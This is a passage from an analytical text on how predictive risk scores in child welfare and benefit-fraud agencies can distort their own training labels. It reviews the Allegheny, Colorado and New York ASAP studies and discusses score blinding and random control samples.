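The children nevertheless seem to have done better. Injury-related hospital admissions were 21 per cent lower in the group with visible scores, at about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17. This difference is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.068), but the difference in a broader index of hospital visits is significant (p = 0.046).

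Grimon and Mills think that the score summarised the family's history and left the teams more time to consider the new allegation. Notes from the meetings support this, since teams with the score mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often. These teams also made better choices about which children investigators should see. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of those children, compared with 6 per cent for teams without the score.

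If this is right, staff can benefit from a score without making their decisions resemble it, and the decision route would be very weak. However, the trial provides little evidence about removal, the outcome the model predicts, because it had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15 per cent change in removals. Vaithianathan, who developed the tool, also co-leads the research programme that includes the trial.

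### Where on the scale staff respond

An average across all scores can hide a strong response to a few of them. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of 41 meetings held in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. The meetings covered 207 reports. The county chose at random which teams could see scores, and those teams looked up each score only after discussing the report and reaching an initial view.

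Workers found middling scores of little use. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". They paid more attention to very high and very low scores, but mostly as confirmation, and nobody in the transcripts questioned a score that matched their own view. When a score did not match, they usually found reasons to discount it. One team closed a report despite a score of 19, reasoning that the concerns in the file were old and the county had already investigated them.

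The score changed only two decisions. The team moved from closing the report to following it up in both cases, where the scores were 16 and 20. Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but with so few reports, their estimate is compatible with the odds of investigation being about three times as high for a family scoring 20 as for a family scoring 1. The procedure may also have limited the score's influence, because people can be reluctant to reverse a view they have just stated to colleagues.

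A larger randomised trial in the same county found a similar asymmetry. According to Eiermann and colleagues, workers who could see scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, and no less likely to close low-risk ones.

The score had greater consequences in Northampton County, where supervisors received it along with the usual case records. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a randomised study of access to the score, covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Access increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, but changed little for the others.

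This is the most direct evidence for the decision route, because tools like Allegheny's predict foster placement. If a county retrained such a model on these placements, more of the highest-ranked children would be labeled "yes" partly because supervisors had seen the ranking.

The extra placements may have been good decisions. Access to the score also reduced later reports of maltreatment, although removing a child from a home can itself reduce reports about that home. But even if every extra placement protected a child, the new labels would make the model look more accurate than it was before anyone saw its scores.

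The colours used to display a score can also affect staff decisions. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States whose tool colours its scores from green to red. Families just above the cut-off for red have almost the same predicted risk as families just below it, but teams were more likely to investigate those just above and to choose the more formal type of investigation. Most of the other colour changes had no clear effect. The change from "very low" to "low" risk went with fewer investigations, which is hard to explain and may be a chance result.

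The main part of that study relies on a limitation in the county's case system, which could show the score in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk families but did not change investigations of high-risk families.

This study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Timestamps from before the launch were too unreliable to show whether morning and afternoon teams already behaved differently. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 per cent of cases and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average score was 11 in both. The mix of allegations also differed. The draft describes the effect on low-risk families as an increase in one sentence and a decrease elsewhere.

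### When the displayed score is wrong

After Allegheny County launched its tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the screen sometimes displayed the wrong score. Most of the errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that includes the launch, and recalculated the correct scores afterwards.

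The county investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after the launch, but it chose them differently. Among families whose correct placement score was 18 or more, the share it investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. The county's default of investigating reports with such scores probably contributed to the rise.

Screeners partly compensated for wrong scores. They investigated 66 per cent of the reports that the screen labelled "mandatory", but only 57 per cent of those that had the label by mistake. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the families whose correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest.

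These figures show that screeners used other information. Comparing families with the same correct score but different displayed scores is a better way to measure how much the displayed score swayed screeners. Among families who should have had the "mandatory" label, screeners investigated about the same share even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

That is hard to reconcile with the 13-point rise after the launch. Perhaps the tool made screeners pay more attention to family history, which they could also read for themselves. Something else may have changed in the county, although De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign of a change in policy or types of calls. The fault was not random either, since it affected families with particular kinds of records.

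The result is reassuring about software faults, but less so about feedback loops. Screeners could catch these errors because they still had the correct records, but checking the records does not reveal the errors a feedback loop produces. If a model scores a family too highly because the county used to remove children from similar families, the score is consistent with the file. An inspector on Mill Street could notice that the software had counted ten earlier violations instead of one, but not that the building next door had unrecorded violations.

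### Racial gaps in Allegheny

Rittenhouse and colleagues used the before-and-after design to study racial disparities. Their data include 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool launched, screeners investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving white children. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points after the launch.

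The gap in removals within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or 48 per cent. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated this using abuse reports, which the county must always investigate, as a comparison group. A change that affected both kinds of report probably did not come from the tool.

Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that they built the tool under contract and still worked with the county on other projects. This does not invalidate the results, but a replication by researchers with no stake in the tool would be valuable. The evidence in the 2024 version of the paper is also more mixed than the headline figures. The estimate for removals was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the screening gap partly returned in later years, although the narrowing lasted among the highest-scoring reports.

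De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after the launch, investigation rates for the highest-scoring reports rose for Black children and slightly more for white children. The reduction therefore did not come only from investigating fewer Black families.

Screeners also became more alike. Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated a racial gap for each of 29 screeners and found that the gaps varied much less after the launch. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says more consistent use of data was one of the county's aims. Consistency is fairer to families, because their treatment depends less on who answers the phone. But disagreement between screeners is useful for training a model, because it leads the county to investigate some families whom most screeners would pass over. As screeners become more consistent, the county gets fewer labels for such families.

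*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared screeners' decisions in Allegheny with those the tool would have made alone. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises the study as finding that workers reduced the tool's racial bias by overriding its mistakes. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to work without people.

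A bigger problem here is that the comparison measures how often staff disagree with the tool, not how much it influences them. For example, a tool alone might investigate 60 per cent of Black families and 40 per cent of white families, while screeners who never look at its scores investigate 50 and 45 per cent. The comparison would make it look as if the screeners had cut the gap from 20 points to 5, although they had not corrected anything. The comparison is still useful evidence against full automation. Grimon and Mills reach a similar conclusion in Colorado, where they estimate that the tool alone would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did.

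### Reliance can change after the launch

Most of these measurements come from the first year or two of a tool's use, when many staff had learned the job without it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Because turnover in this work is high, an agency that measures weak reliance at launch could have much stronger reliance five years later, without any change in policy.

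Haim and Vaithianathan found the opposite trend, with the score's effects fading even though staff consulted it more often. Staff may have stopped caring about the score, or they may have learned its patterns and begun applying them to every case. If they had learned its patterns, decisions with and without a visible score would look the same, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the tool had no influence.

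The same problem could affect the Colorado trial, where one pool of workers decided cases both with and without a visible score. Grimon and Mills found no clear sign of such learning, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. An agency can watch for changes in how much staff rely on the score by continuing to hide it in a small random share of cases, and by analysing new and experienced staff separately. To detect patterns staff have learned from the tool, it would also need to compare them with staff who have never used it.

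### How much partial reliance matters

The file-number example used ε for how far a score shifts officials' decisions towards it. If a model predicts a rate ten points higher for one group than for another, and that prediction adds two points to the gap in officials' decisions, ε is 0.2.

Now suppose that officials with no score uphold allegations against one group 10 percentage points more often than against another, on the same facts. A model trained on their decisions learns the 10-point gap. Once officials can see its scores, the gap in their decisions becomes 10 + 10ε, and the next model learns this wider gap. If ε stays below 1, the gap approaches

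10 / (1 − ε).

The table shows the gap in decisions, in percentage points, for four values of ε.

| Reliance (ε) | With the first model | After one retraining | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.0 | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| 0.8 | 18.0 | 24.4 | 50.0 |
| 1.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 | Keeps growing until something else limits it |

Weak reliance on the scores therefore adds little to the original gap, but doesn't remove it. Even if officials ignore the scores completely, every new model learns the same 10-point gap from their decisions.

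An average ε can be misleading because staff respond unevenly to scores. If officials respond to the top tenth of scores with ε = 0.6 and ignore the rest, the average is 0.06. The formula then gives a long-run gap of 10.6 points, which an auditor might reasonably dismiss. But if the original gap among top-scoring cases is also 10 points, it will grow to 25.

Agencies concentrate their attention on the highest-scoring cases, which also produce most of the recorded outcomes. The Colorado tool put the chance of removal at less than 0.5 per cent for a score of 1, 14 per cent for a score of 15 and 48 per cent for a score of 20. An audit should therefore estimate how much staff rely on the score separately for each score band, and plan to include enough high-scoring cases to do so.

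This formula applies when staff who see the score also produce the label, as when they uphold an allegation. In Allegheny, screeners see the score but investigators do not. The rise from 58 to 71 per cent means 13 more investigations for every 100 high-scoring families, but the placement model is trained only on families the county has investigated. The extra investigations therefore change which families have labels (the detection route) but do not directly make any label a "yes". The Northampton result is more worrying for the decision route because the score changed placements themselves.

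### Why no study has tested the whole loop

These studies measure how a score changes decisions, but none follows a model through repeated retraining to see whether the changed decisions alter later scores. The models in Grimon and Mills's trial and in Haim and Vaithianathan's study were both trained on records from 2010 to 2014, before staff saw scores. Douglas County's model was trained on records from other counties around Denver, so decisions by the county's own staff had not contributed to it.

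Much of the difficulty is the time involved. If a model predicts removal within two years, each label takes two years to complete. The label for a child whose family was reported in the last month of the 17-month Colorado trial would be complete about 41 months after the trial began. The county would then have to retrain the model, put it into use and wait another two years for the next set of labels. By then there would be no comparison group, because the score became available for every family when the trial ended.

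Allegheny has used its tool for longer and changed the model several times in 2018 and 2019. Rittenhouse and colleagues mainly used scores from the third version, recalculated for reports as far back as 2013, so that they could compare similar families across years. This is sensible for studying disparities, but it removes any drift between versions, which a study of the feedback loop would need to measure.

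A randomised trial could test one cycle of the feedback loop more directly. Researchers would fit one model to the cases where scores were hidden from staff and another to the cases where staff saw them, then score the same new families with both. If the second model gave higher scores than the first to the kinds of families that the original model had ranked highly, showing staff the scores would have changed the labels.

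The Colorado trial is far too small for this test. About 2 per cent of its children entered foster care, or roughly 94 children (47 in each group), whereas the original model had several hundred inputs and was trained on about 500,000 records. To run the test, several counties would have to pool their trials, or one large agency would have to keep hiding scores at random for years.

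## Hide the score from the staff who decide

Measuring how much staff rely on a score can take years, but an agency can stop them seeing it from the first day. Hiding the score, or score blinding, costs little and works even if nobody knows how strongly staff would have reacted to it. Its main weakness is that staff can often guess the score.

### Three levels of blinding

The housing inspectorate could begin by deleting the score of 82 from the Mill Street worksheet and leaving the words "priority visit". The inspector would no longer know whether the building had scored 82 or 99, but would still know that the model had picked it.

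At the second level, the inspectorate also deletes "priority visit". Britain's model for benefit advances likewise hides its flags from caseworkers. Hiding the score works if inspectors get their work from several sources, such as complaints and routine visits. If every visit comes from the model's list, inspectors can assume that every building on the worksheet has a high score.

At the third level, the inspectorate mixes in buildings the model did not flag and gives them the same worksheet, checklist and visiting time. If 800 of 1,000 visits go to flagged buildings, an inspector who always guesses "flagged" is right four times in five. If 500 do, the same guess is right only half the time. But each visit to an unflagged building uses time that could have gone to a flagged one.

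| What the agency hides | Decision route | Detection route | History route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score | Partly closed, since staff can still react to the flag | Open | Open |
| The score and the flag | Closed if staff cannot guess | Open | Open |
| Both, with unflagged cases mixed in | Closed if both kinds of case get the same treatment | Narrower, since some unflagged cases now have labels | Open |

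The last two columns change so little because hiding the score affects what staff know, while the routes in those columns depend on where staff go and what they write down.

Hiding where a recommendation came from is much weaker than any of these levels. In May 2023, New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS), which investigates child abuse and neglect, introduced a model to identify families unlikely to need further involvement. The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2024) explains that only deputy directors could see the model's recommendations. On day 40 of an investigation, these directors discussed with the caseworker whether to close the case before the usual 60 days. Caseworkers were not told that the recommendation came from a model, "to not bias the decision-making process".

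But the caseworker still heard the recommendation, now from a senior manager, and may have found that harder to reject than a computer's suggestion. Closing a case early also removes up to 20 days in which the agency could have found a reason to stay involved, which makes the prediction more likely to come true. The city's list for the following year no longer includes this model.

### New York's ASAP tool

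ACS has used a more carefully blinded tool, the Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol (ASAP), since May 2018. According to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the agency conducts about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality assurance unit has time to review about 3,000 of them while they are still open. On day 10 of an investigation, the model estimates each child's chance of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The investigation's score is the highest estimate for any child in it, and the unit reviews the investigations with the highest scores.

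ACS uses the model only to choose investigations for review, and says the model does not support any other decision about services or interventions for a family. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators receive the scores. If reviewers find gaps in required documentation or practice, they speak to the field office and check that it has dealt with the gaps.

This design is fairly cautious because every family on the list already has an investigator, so a low score does not prevent an investigation, and nobody sees a score they could defer to. But the reviewers have only the first level of blinding. Their published task is to review the investigations with the highest predicted risk, so they can infer that any case they receive ranked in roughly the top 6 per cent.

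Investigators start at the second level, because ACS does not tell them when the model flags a case, but they may not stay there. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (May 2025) draws on an internal audit that the outlet obtained through a records request. It reports that a senior specialist may hold an "action meeting" with the investigators and direct them to take steps they might otherwise have skipped. An ACS spokesperson said these steps could include interviewing relatives and other people who know the family, referring the family to services, and consulting clinical experts or the agency's family court lawyers.

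Those steps go well beyond checking paperwork. An investigator called to such a meeting has good reason to suspect that the case was flagged, and a senior colleague's concern could influence them as much as seeing the score would.

The audited version of the model had 279 inputs, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number and ages of the child's siblings, and the caretaker's physical and mental health. It also used the number of calls about the child and their length in minutes. The audit found that the model predicted severe harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one or the caretaker had misused drugs or alcohol. But the audit reported that predictions about hundreds of cases were "more likely to be incorrect than correct".

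An earlier presentation, *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services* (Weiner and Chor, 2019), describes a cut-off that flagged half of the children who later had a substantiated allegation of severe harm and 12 per cent of those who did not. Since 5.7 per cent of all the children had such a finding, the rate was about one in five among flagged children and one in thirty among the rest. The flag is therefore informative, but a reviewer who treated it as a diagnosis would usually be wrong.

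ACS has not studied whether the extra review changes how a case ends, including whether the child is removed. The spokesperson told The Markup that designing such an experiment was not feasible. That may be true of a trial that denied reviews to the highest-risk families. But the unit can review only 200 or 300 cases a month, so some investigations just miss the cut-off. Comparing them with investigations that just made it would show the effect of a review near the cut-off without taking a review away from any family. By May 2025, the agency had seven years of such cases.

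### Which cases the model learned from

Published accounts of ASAP's training data differ. The Markup reports that ACS used cases from 2013 and 2014, and Weiner and Chor give the same years for a "severe harm" model. That model appears to be ASAP, since New York City's 2021 disclosures list a "Severe Harm Predictive Model" with the same purpose and starting month. But the city's 2024 report and the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025) say the data came from investigations closed between April 2014 and April 2016. The 2026 report gives the period as 2012 to 2022.

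These accounts probably describe successive versions. Other details changed too. The 2019 presentation describes about 200 predictors, including the child's race, and a prediction on day 7. The audited version had 279 inputs and did not use race explicitly, and the city's reports put the prediction on day 10. According to the 2026 report, ACS also retrained the model on new cases in 2025, partly because changes in policy and practice had made the old data less representative.

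The dates show whether ASAP could have influenced its own labels. A label can depend on anything that happens in the 24 months after closing, so the last column of the table adds two years to the last closing date.

| Account | Investigations in the training data | Labels could depend on events up to |
|---|---|---|
| Weiner and Chor; The Markup | Ended 2013–2014 | December 2016 |
| City reports of 2024 and 2025 | Closed April 2014–April 2016 | April 2018 |
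| City report of 2026 | Closed 2012–2022 | Late 2024 |

The first two sets of labels were complete before ASAP began in May 2018, the second by only a month. But ACS tested the second version on investigations closed as late as April 2017, whose labels could cover events up to April 2019. ASAP reviews could therefore have affected some of the evidence for that version's accuracy.

The current version is much more exposed to feedback because its training data include about four and a half years of investigations from after the launch. If the unit reviewed 3,000 a year throughout, it reviewed nearly 14,000 of those investigations because an earlier version had ranked them highly. The city doesn't mention correcting for this in its description of the retraining.

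### What blinding leaves open

Suppose ASAP ranks a family near the top, and the reviewer asks the investigator to interview an aunt. The aunt describes a bruise, and the investigator substantiates an allegation of physical abuse. Nobody has seen a score, and the finding may well be correct. But the family ranked 3,001st had no reviewer, so nobody interviewed the aunt in that case.

Here the detection route works through the depth of each investigation. All 50,000 families have an investigator, so all can have a label, but the agency investigates some more thoroughly than others.

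The finding can enter the data in two places. It would count as a "yes" for an investigation of the same child in the previous two years. It would also become a past finding that can raise the child's next score, making another review more likely if someone reports the family again. It may not count as the label for the reviewed investigation itself, because ACS describes its target outcome as *future* severe harm.

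An invented example shows how such findings affect retraining. For simplicity, each investigation's finding is also its training label. The model flags 3,000 families for review and ranks another 3,000 just below them. The two groups are in equal danger, and without a review, investigators would substantiate abuse in 10 per cent of each. A review raises the rate to 13 per cent. The agency therefore records 390 findings in the flagged group and 300 in the other.

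The review itself has raised the hit rate from 10 to 13 per cent, which makes the model look better. If the agency retrains on these records, the new model will rate families like those in the first group as 30 per cent more dangerous. It will flag the same kinds of family again, their reviews will again produce findings in 13 per cent of cases, and the next retraining will appear to confirm the ranking.

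The records show a difference between two equally dangerous groups whether or not the 90 additional findings are correct. If the findings are mistakes, the first group's rate is too high. If they are real cases of abuse that only a review would uncover, the first group's rate is right, but the second group has about 90 similar cases that nobody has found.

The gap does not keep growing, because each round of reviews adds the same three points, but it is hard to reverse. If danger increases in the second group, the model will still score the first group higher until investigators substantiate more than 13 per cent of the second group's cases without a review. Danger in the second group could therefore rise by more than a quarter without changing who gets reviewed.

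Training on older data weakens the effect. If records of the flagged kinds of family were spread evenly over a training period from 2012 to 2022, about 42 per cent would date from after ASAP's launch, and the model would learn a rate of about 11.3 per cent for those families. But each time the agency drops an old year and adds a new one, the learned rate moves closer to 13 per cent.

Hiding the scores limits the distortion in this example to three points. If investigators could see the scores and their reliance on them, ε, was 0.5, the review would still add three points, but investigators would also respond to the gap that the model predicted. By the formula for partial reliance, the gap would then approach 3 / (1 − 0.5), or 6 points.

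The agency can deal with those three points by recording which investigations had a review. Analysts could then estimate the effect of a review by comparing cases on either side of the cut-off, and subtract it before retraining. This correction would be imperfect, because a review might have a larger effect in the highest-risk cases than near the cut-off, but it would be better than treating findings with and without a review as equivalent.

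Feedback through a family's history with the agency needs a separate fix. Defector, an online magazine, objects that ASAP counts past involvement with ACS even if the agency found no abuse or neglect. An action meeting can add to the file by sending investigators to more people for more information. *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) describes how caseworkers ask parents to sign forms that release medical and mental health records. Parents described signing under pressure, sometimes in a hospital, and the city's models later drew inputs from their answers and records. A family that was investigated especially thoroughly may therefore start its next investigation with more entries that can raise its score. To limit this, the agency would have to drop, or at least discount, inputs that its own reviews produce.

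### Allegheny's blinded investigators

Allegheny County hides the score from investigators and their supervisors, so they decide whether a family needs services without knowing how the model ranked it.

The rule was important to the evaluation the county commissioned from Stanford University. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016, before the tool was in use, with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They measured accuracy as the share of investigations that led to further action or another report within two months, which rose from 42.9 to 46.6 per cent.

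Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) argues that case openings are a good measure of the tool's accuracy because investigators decide independently of the score. If investigators had seen the scores, the scores could have led some of them to open cases, which would have raised the tool's measured accuracy. The county concludes that the increase in case openings reflects a real change in which families screeners sent for investigation.

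Blinding supports that conclusion, but investigators' habits, as well as danger, can still affect whether a case is opened. "Further action" also includes linking a report to a case that is already open, so some of the increase could come from families the county was already working with.

The rate also rose unevenly, from 39.3 to 46.4 per cent for white children but only from 47.3 to 47.5 per cent for Black children. A separate analysis of monthly trends showed a jump of about 10 percentage points when the tool came into full use, followed by a decline of about half a point a month. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince describe the overall effect as modest, which seems right.

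Their second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), compared the same period before the tool with the period after a major update in October 2019, and found a different pattern. In the later period, the families screeners sent for investigation had higher scores on average, but the chance that an investigation led to services was 8 percentage points lower.

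If investigators had been guessing the scores and following them, that chance would probably have risen. It fell, which suggests that the blinding worked, but the evidence is weak because the pandemic began during the later period and the county had changed other policies. The rate also fell for reports of abuse, which the county must investigate whatever the score. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they cannot fully separate the tool's effects from these other changes.

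The same fall shows that the evaluators' conclusions can depend heavily on which outcome they measure. The decisions to investigate had become less accurate if judged by services alone. But removals within 180 days of an investigation also fell, by 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 points after reports of abuse. The county may have been investigating less suitable families, or it may have become more reluctant to open cases and remove children. Blinding the investigators cannot show which happened, because their standards can still change over the years.

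### What an investigator can infer from being sent

An investigator can infer something about a hidden score from a screener's decision to investigate the report, since the score may have influenced that decision. In Allegheny, this clue is usually weak. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that screeners investigated 61 per cent of children in the highest category, 47 per cent of those with high scores, 42 per cent with medium scores and 31 per cent with low scores. In the data for the first evaluation, a quarter of reported children were in the highest category. Together, these figures suggest that about a third of investigated children were in that category.

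Being sent therefore raises the chance of a top score from about 25 to 33 per cent. Investigators also receive the abuse reports the county must investigate. High-scoring and low-scoring families arrive through the same channel, so the county gets much of the benefit of the third level without arranging it. ASAP's reviewers do not get this mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases.

Details of an individual case can reveal more about the hidden score. If the only allegation is that a teenager has missed some school, an experienced investigator may reason that screeners seldom send such reports for investigation, so the score was probably high. The investigator might then look harder for something serious. This clue is strongest for the weakest allegations, where the score is most likely to have determined whether the family was investigated.

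Staff may also hear about the score. In ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, a lawyer says that when a couple asked their Allegheny caseworker how to regain custody of their daughter, the caseworker replied that the case was "high-risk" and mentioned "the machine". This is one second-hand story, and the caseworker may have been guessing. But if it is accurate, the caseworker had a belief about the score, which could influence decisions just as much if it was wrong.

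An agency can check whether scores are leaking to staff by asking them to guess which cases were flagged. It might take 100 closed cases, half of them flagged, and ask each investigator which ones were. An investigator could get 70 right without a leak, because high-risk files often look high-risk, so the agency should also give the same files to colleagues who did not work on the cases. If the colleagues get 68 right, the investigators learned little beyond what was in the files. If the colleagues get only 55 right, something about the way the cases arrived revealed the flag to the investigators.

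### Errors that staff can no longer catch

Hiding the score from staff makes it harder to notice when the score is wrong. Allegheny's screeners can report scores that look wrong to them, and they partly compensated for the software fault that displayed incorrect ones. ASAP's reviewers and investigators can't do this because they don't see the scores. If the database merged the files of two women with the same name, the person most likely to notice would be an investigator who visits one of them at home, but that investigator wouldn't see the resulting score.

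The agency can separate checking scores from deciding cases. A small data team that decides no cases could see the scores and inputs and look for merged files, impossible dates and sudden jumps. Investigators could report factual errors in a family's record without knowing how those errors affected the score. These checks would catch wrong inputs but miss a score that is wrong for reasons outside the file, such as a recent move away from a violent partner.

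An agency could also reveal the score after the investigator has entered a finding they can no longer change. The investigator could then explain why a score looks wrong without affecting the label. But investigators would gradually learn which kinds of families the model ranks highly, and could apply that knowledge to later cases. The agency could limit this by revealing only a sample of scores.

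Hiding the score also deprives staff of any help it offers. In the Colorado trial, children seemed to do better when teams could see the score. That is a good reason to let screeners use a score, as Allegheny does, and to hide it from the people who later produce the label. The case for showing it to investigators is weaker, because they can learn about the family directly.

### Telling families without telling staff

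The most serious objection is that ACS tells neither parents nor their lawyers when ASAP flags a case. A lawyer at Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, told The Markup that her organisation sees no sign of such a tool in the documents it receives from the agency. Washington interviewed 13 Black parents in New York, and only two had known about the agency's algorithms. In Ho and Burke's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, the Pittsburgh family lawyer Robin Frank says that families should have a right to all the information in their file.

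According to Defector, ACS argues that ASAP needs no public oversight because it only prioritises cases for staff to review. This is unconvincing, since a review can lead to more interviews with a family's relatives and a consultation with the agency's lawyers, and a parent has a legitimate interest in knowing why that happened. Blinding doesn't justify the secrecy either, because it only requires hiding the score from the staff who decide.

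Hiding the score is difficult in practice because parents talk to investigators. A mother who learns that the model flagged her will probably ask about it at the next visit. If the agency notifies only flagged families, the investigator will know from her question that she was flagged.

The agency can avoid most of this by giving information in two stages. At the start, it could send every family under investigation the same notice, explaining that it uses a model, what kinds of data the model uses, and how parents can see and correct their records. Because every family gets the notice, it reveals nothing about a particular one. After the investigator enters a finding, the agency could disclose whether the model flagged the case, what the score was, and which inputs raised it.

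This would let families challenge wrong inputs early, which is probably more useful than arguing about a number. But they could contest the flag itself only after the extra scrutiny. A proposed New York law, the Digital Fairness Act, would require agencies to inform people subject to automated decision-making tools and let them contest the decisions. The agency could keep investigators blinded only if such a law allowed it to notify families after the finding.

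Waiting to disclose the score is much harder to defend when the agency wants to remove a child, because the family's need to respond should then take priority over clean training data. In New York, ACS could give the score to the family's lawyer when it goes to court, record the disclosure, and exclude any label an investigator produced afterwards from retraining. Few cases end in removal, so the model would lose few labels, although some would come from the most serious cases.

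Allegheny could not do the same, because its model predicts placement and leaving out every family in court would remove almost every placement from the data. But by the time the county files a petition, its own staff have already decided, without seeing the score, to seek removal, so the main person it still needs to hide the score from is the judge.

The county has tried to hide the score from decision-makers. EFF, an American digital rights group, reports that the county resisted when a judge asked to see a family's score, because it did not want the number to influence the proceedings. EFF argues this suggests the scores are too unreliable for a court but acceptable for targeting families.

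Information can be useful for deciding where to look and still be a poor basis for deciding what happened. Courts often keep a defendant's earlier convictions from a jury for this reason. The judge is the last independent person involved in a placement, and would lose that independence if shown the score. But EFF is right that the county should not decide what a court may see. If a family argues that the score led to an unjustified investigation, another judge could examine the score and its inputs, while the judge who decides where the child will live hears only the evidence about the home.

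## Keep a random sample that the model did not choose

Hiding the score stops it from influencing the people who decide, but the agency still checks mainly the cases that the model selects. To learn about the other cases, it has to check some that the model did not choose. A *random control group* is a set of cases that an agency picks by lottery to check.

Suppose a benefits agency has two groups of 5,000 claims, and 2 per cent of each group, or 100 claims, are fraudulent. The agency checks 900 claims (18 per cent) in the first group and finds 18 frauds. It checks 100 claims (2 per cent) in the second and finds 2. The first group appears to have nine times as much fraud only because the agency checked nine times as many of its claims. Dividing each count by the share checked gives the correct total for both groups, since 18/0.18 = 100 and 2/0.02 = 100.

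This weighting also corrects the urn model's records. Each fraud in the second group counts as 50, because it stands for itself and 49 others that nobody found.

The division works only if the agency picked claims at random within each group. If all 100 checks in the second group had followed tip-offs, the agency might have found 10 frauds, and dividing by 0.02 would give an estimate of 500, five times the true number. Claims that the agency never checks are a worse problem, because there are no findings to weight.

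Selecting claims by lottery avoids both problems. The agency knows p because it sets p, and nothing about a claim, recorded or unrecorded, affects whether it is drawn. Extra checks in one group then produce more findings there but don't raise the estimated rate, so the detection route no longer distorts the estimate.

### What the lottery costs

The estimate for the second group is based on two frauds. If the agency had happened to find one or three, it would have estimated 50 or 150.

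Splitting 500 random checks evenly between two groups gives only a rough estimate of the fraud in each. The agency can expect to find about 5 frauds per group, but chance alone will often produce anything from 1 to 9, which would put the estimate for the whole group anywhere from 20 to 180. More than a third of the time, the agency will find at least twice as many frauds in one group as in the other, even though the two have the same fraud rate. Estimating a 2 per cent rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 random checks in a large group. An agency that can make only 250 a year would need twelve years, and the rate could change in the meantime.

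A small random sample is much better at revealing large changes. If a new kind of fraud spread to 10 per cent of the claims that the model classifies as safe, 250 random checks of those claims would find about 25 cases.

Random checks also use up staff time. If 6 per cent of the claims that a model picks are fraudulent, 500 targeted checks find 30 frauds and 500 random ones find 10, so choosing at random means 20 fewer frauds found. And the lottery puts honest people through a check when nobody had reason to suspect them. But honest people whom the model flags already bear that burden, and without a lottery the agency has no good way to tell whether the model is flagging the right people.

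### The Universal Credit advances model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has the best-documented random control group in a benefits system. New claimants of Universal Credit, a benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, can ask for an advance before their first regular payment. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), DWP has used a machine-learning model since May 2022 to flag requests that may be fraudulent. If a request scores above a threshold, DWP pauses the payment until a caseworker reviews the request.

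According to the Department for Work and Pensions' December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, caseworkers receive a mixture of high-risk requests and control cases. They see no risk rating, and the department does not tell them that the model sent the case. This is the strictest level of score blinding. Before the model and other data-driven checks were introduced, every claimant had to attend a face-to-face appointment to receive an advance.

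*Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fairness assessment that the Department for Work and Pensions published in July 2025, explains that caseworkers receive a random sample of low-risk requests to guard against confirmation bias and to monitor the frauds that the model misses. The department compares how often caseworkers confirm fraud in high-risk requests and in the random sample. For 2024–25, it found the model 2.9 times as effective as the sample.

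That comparison would mean little if caseworkers knew which requests the model had flagged. Suppose the model is worthless, and 5 per cent of requests are fraudulent whether or not it flags them. Caseworkers search the flagged files thoroughly and catch 90 per cent of the frauds, but they skim the control files and catch only 30 per cent. They therefore confirm fraud in 4.5 per cent of flagged requests and 1.5 per cent of controls, and the model appears to find fraud at three times the rate of random selection.

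The department's procedure is a good defence against this if it includes enough controls to keep caseworkers from guessing where a case came from. The department does not disclose how widely it uses the model. Its other fraud checks also produce referrals, which should make the source of any one case harder to guess.

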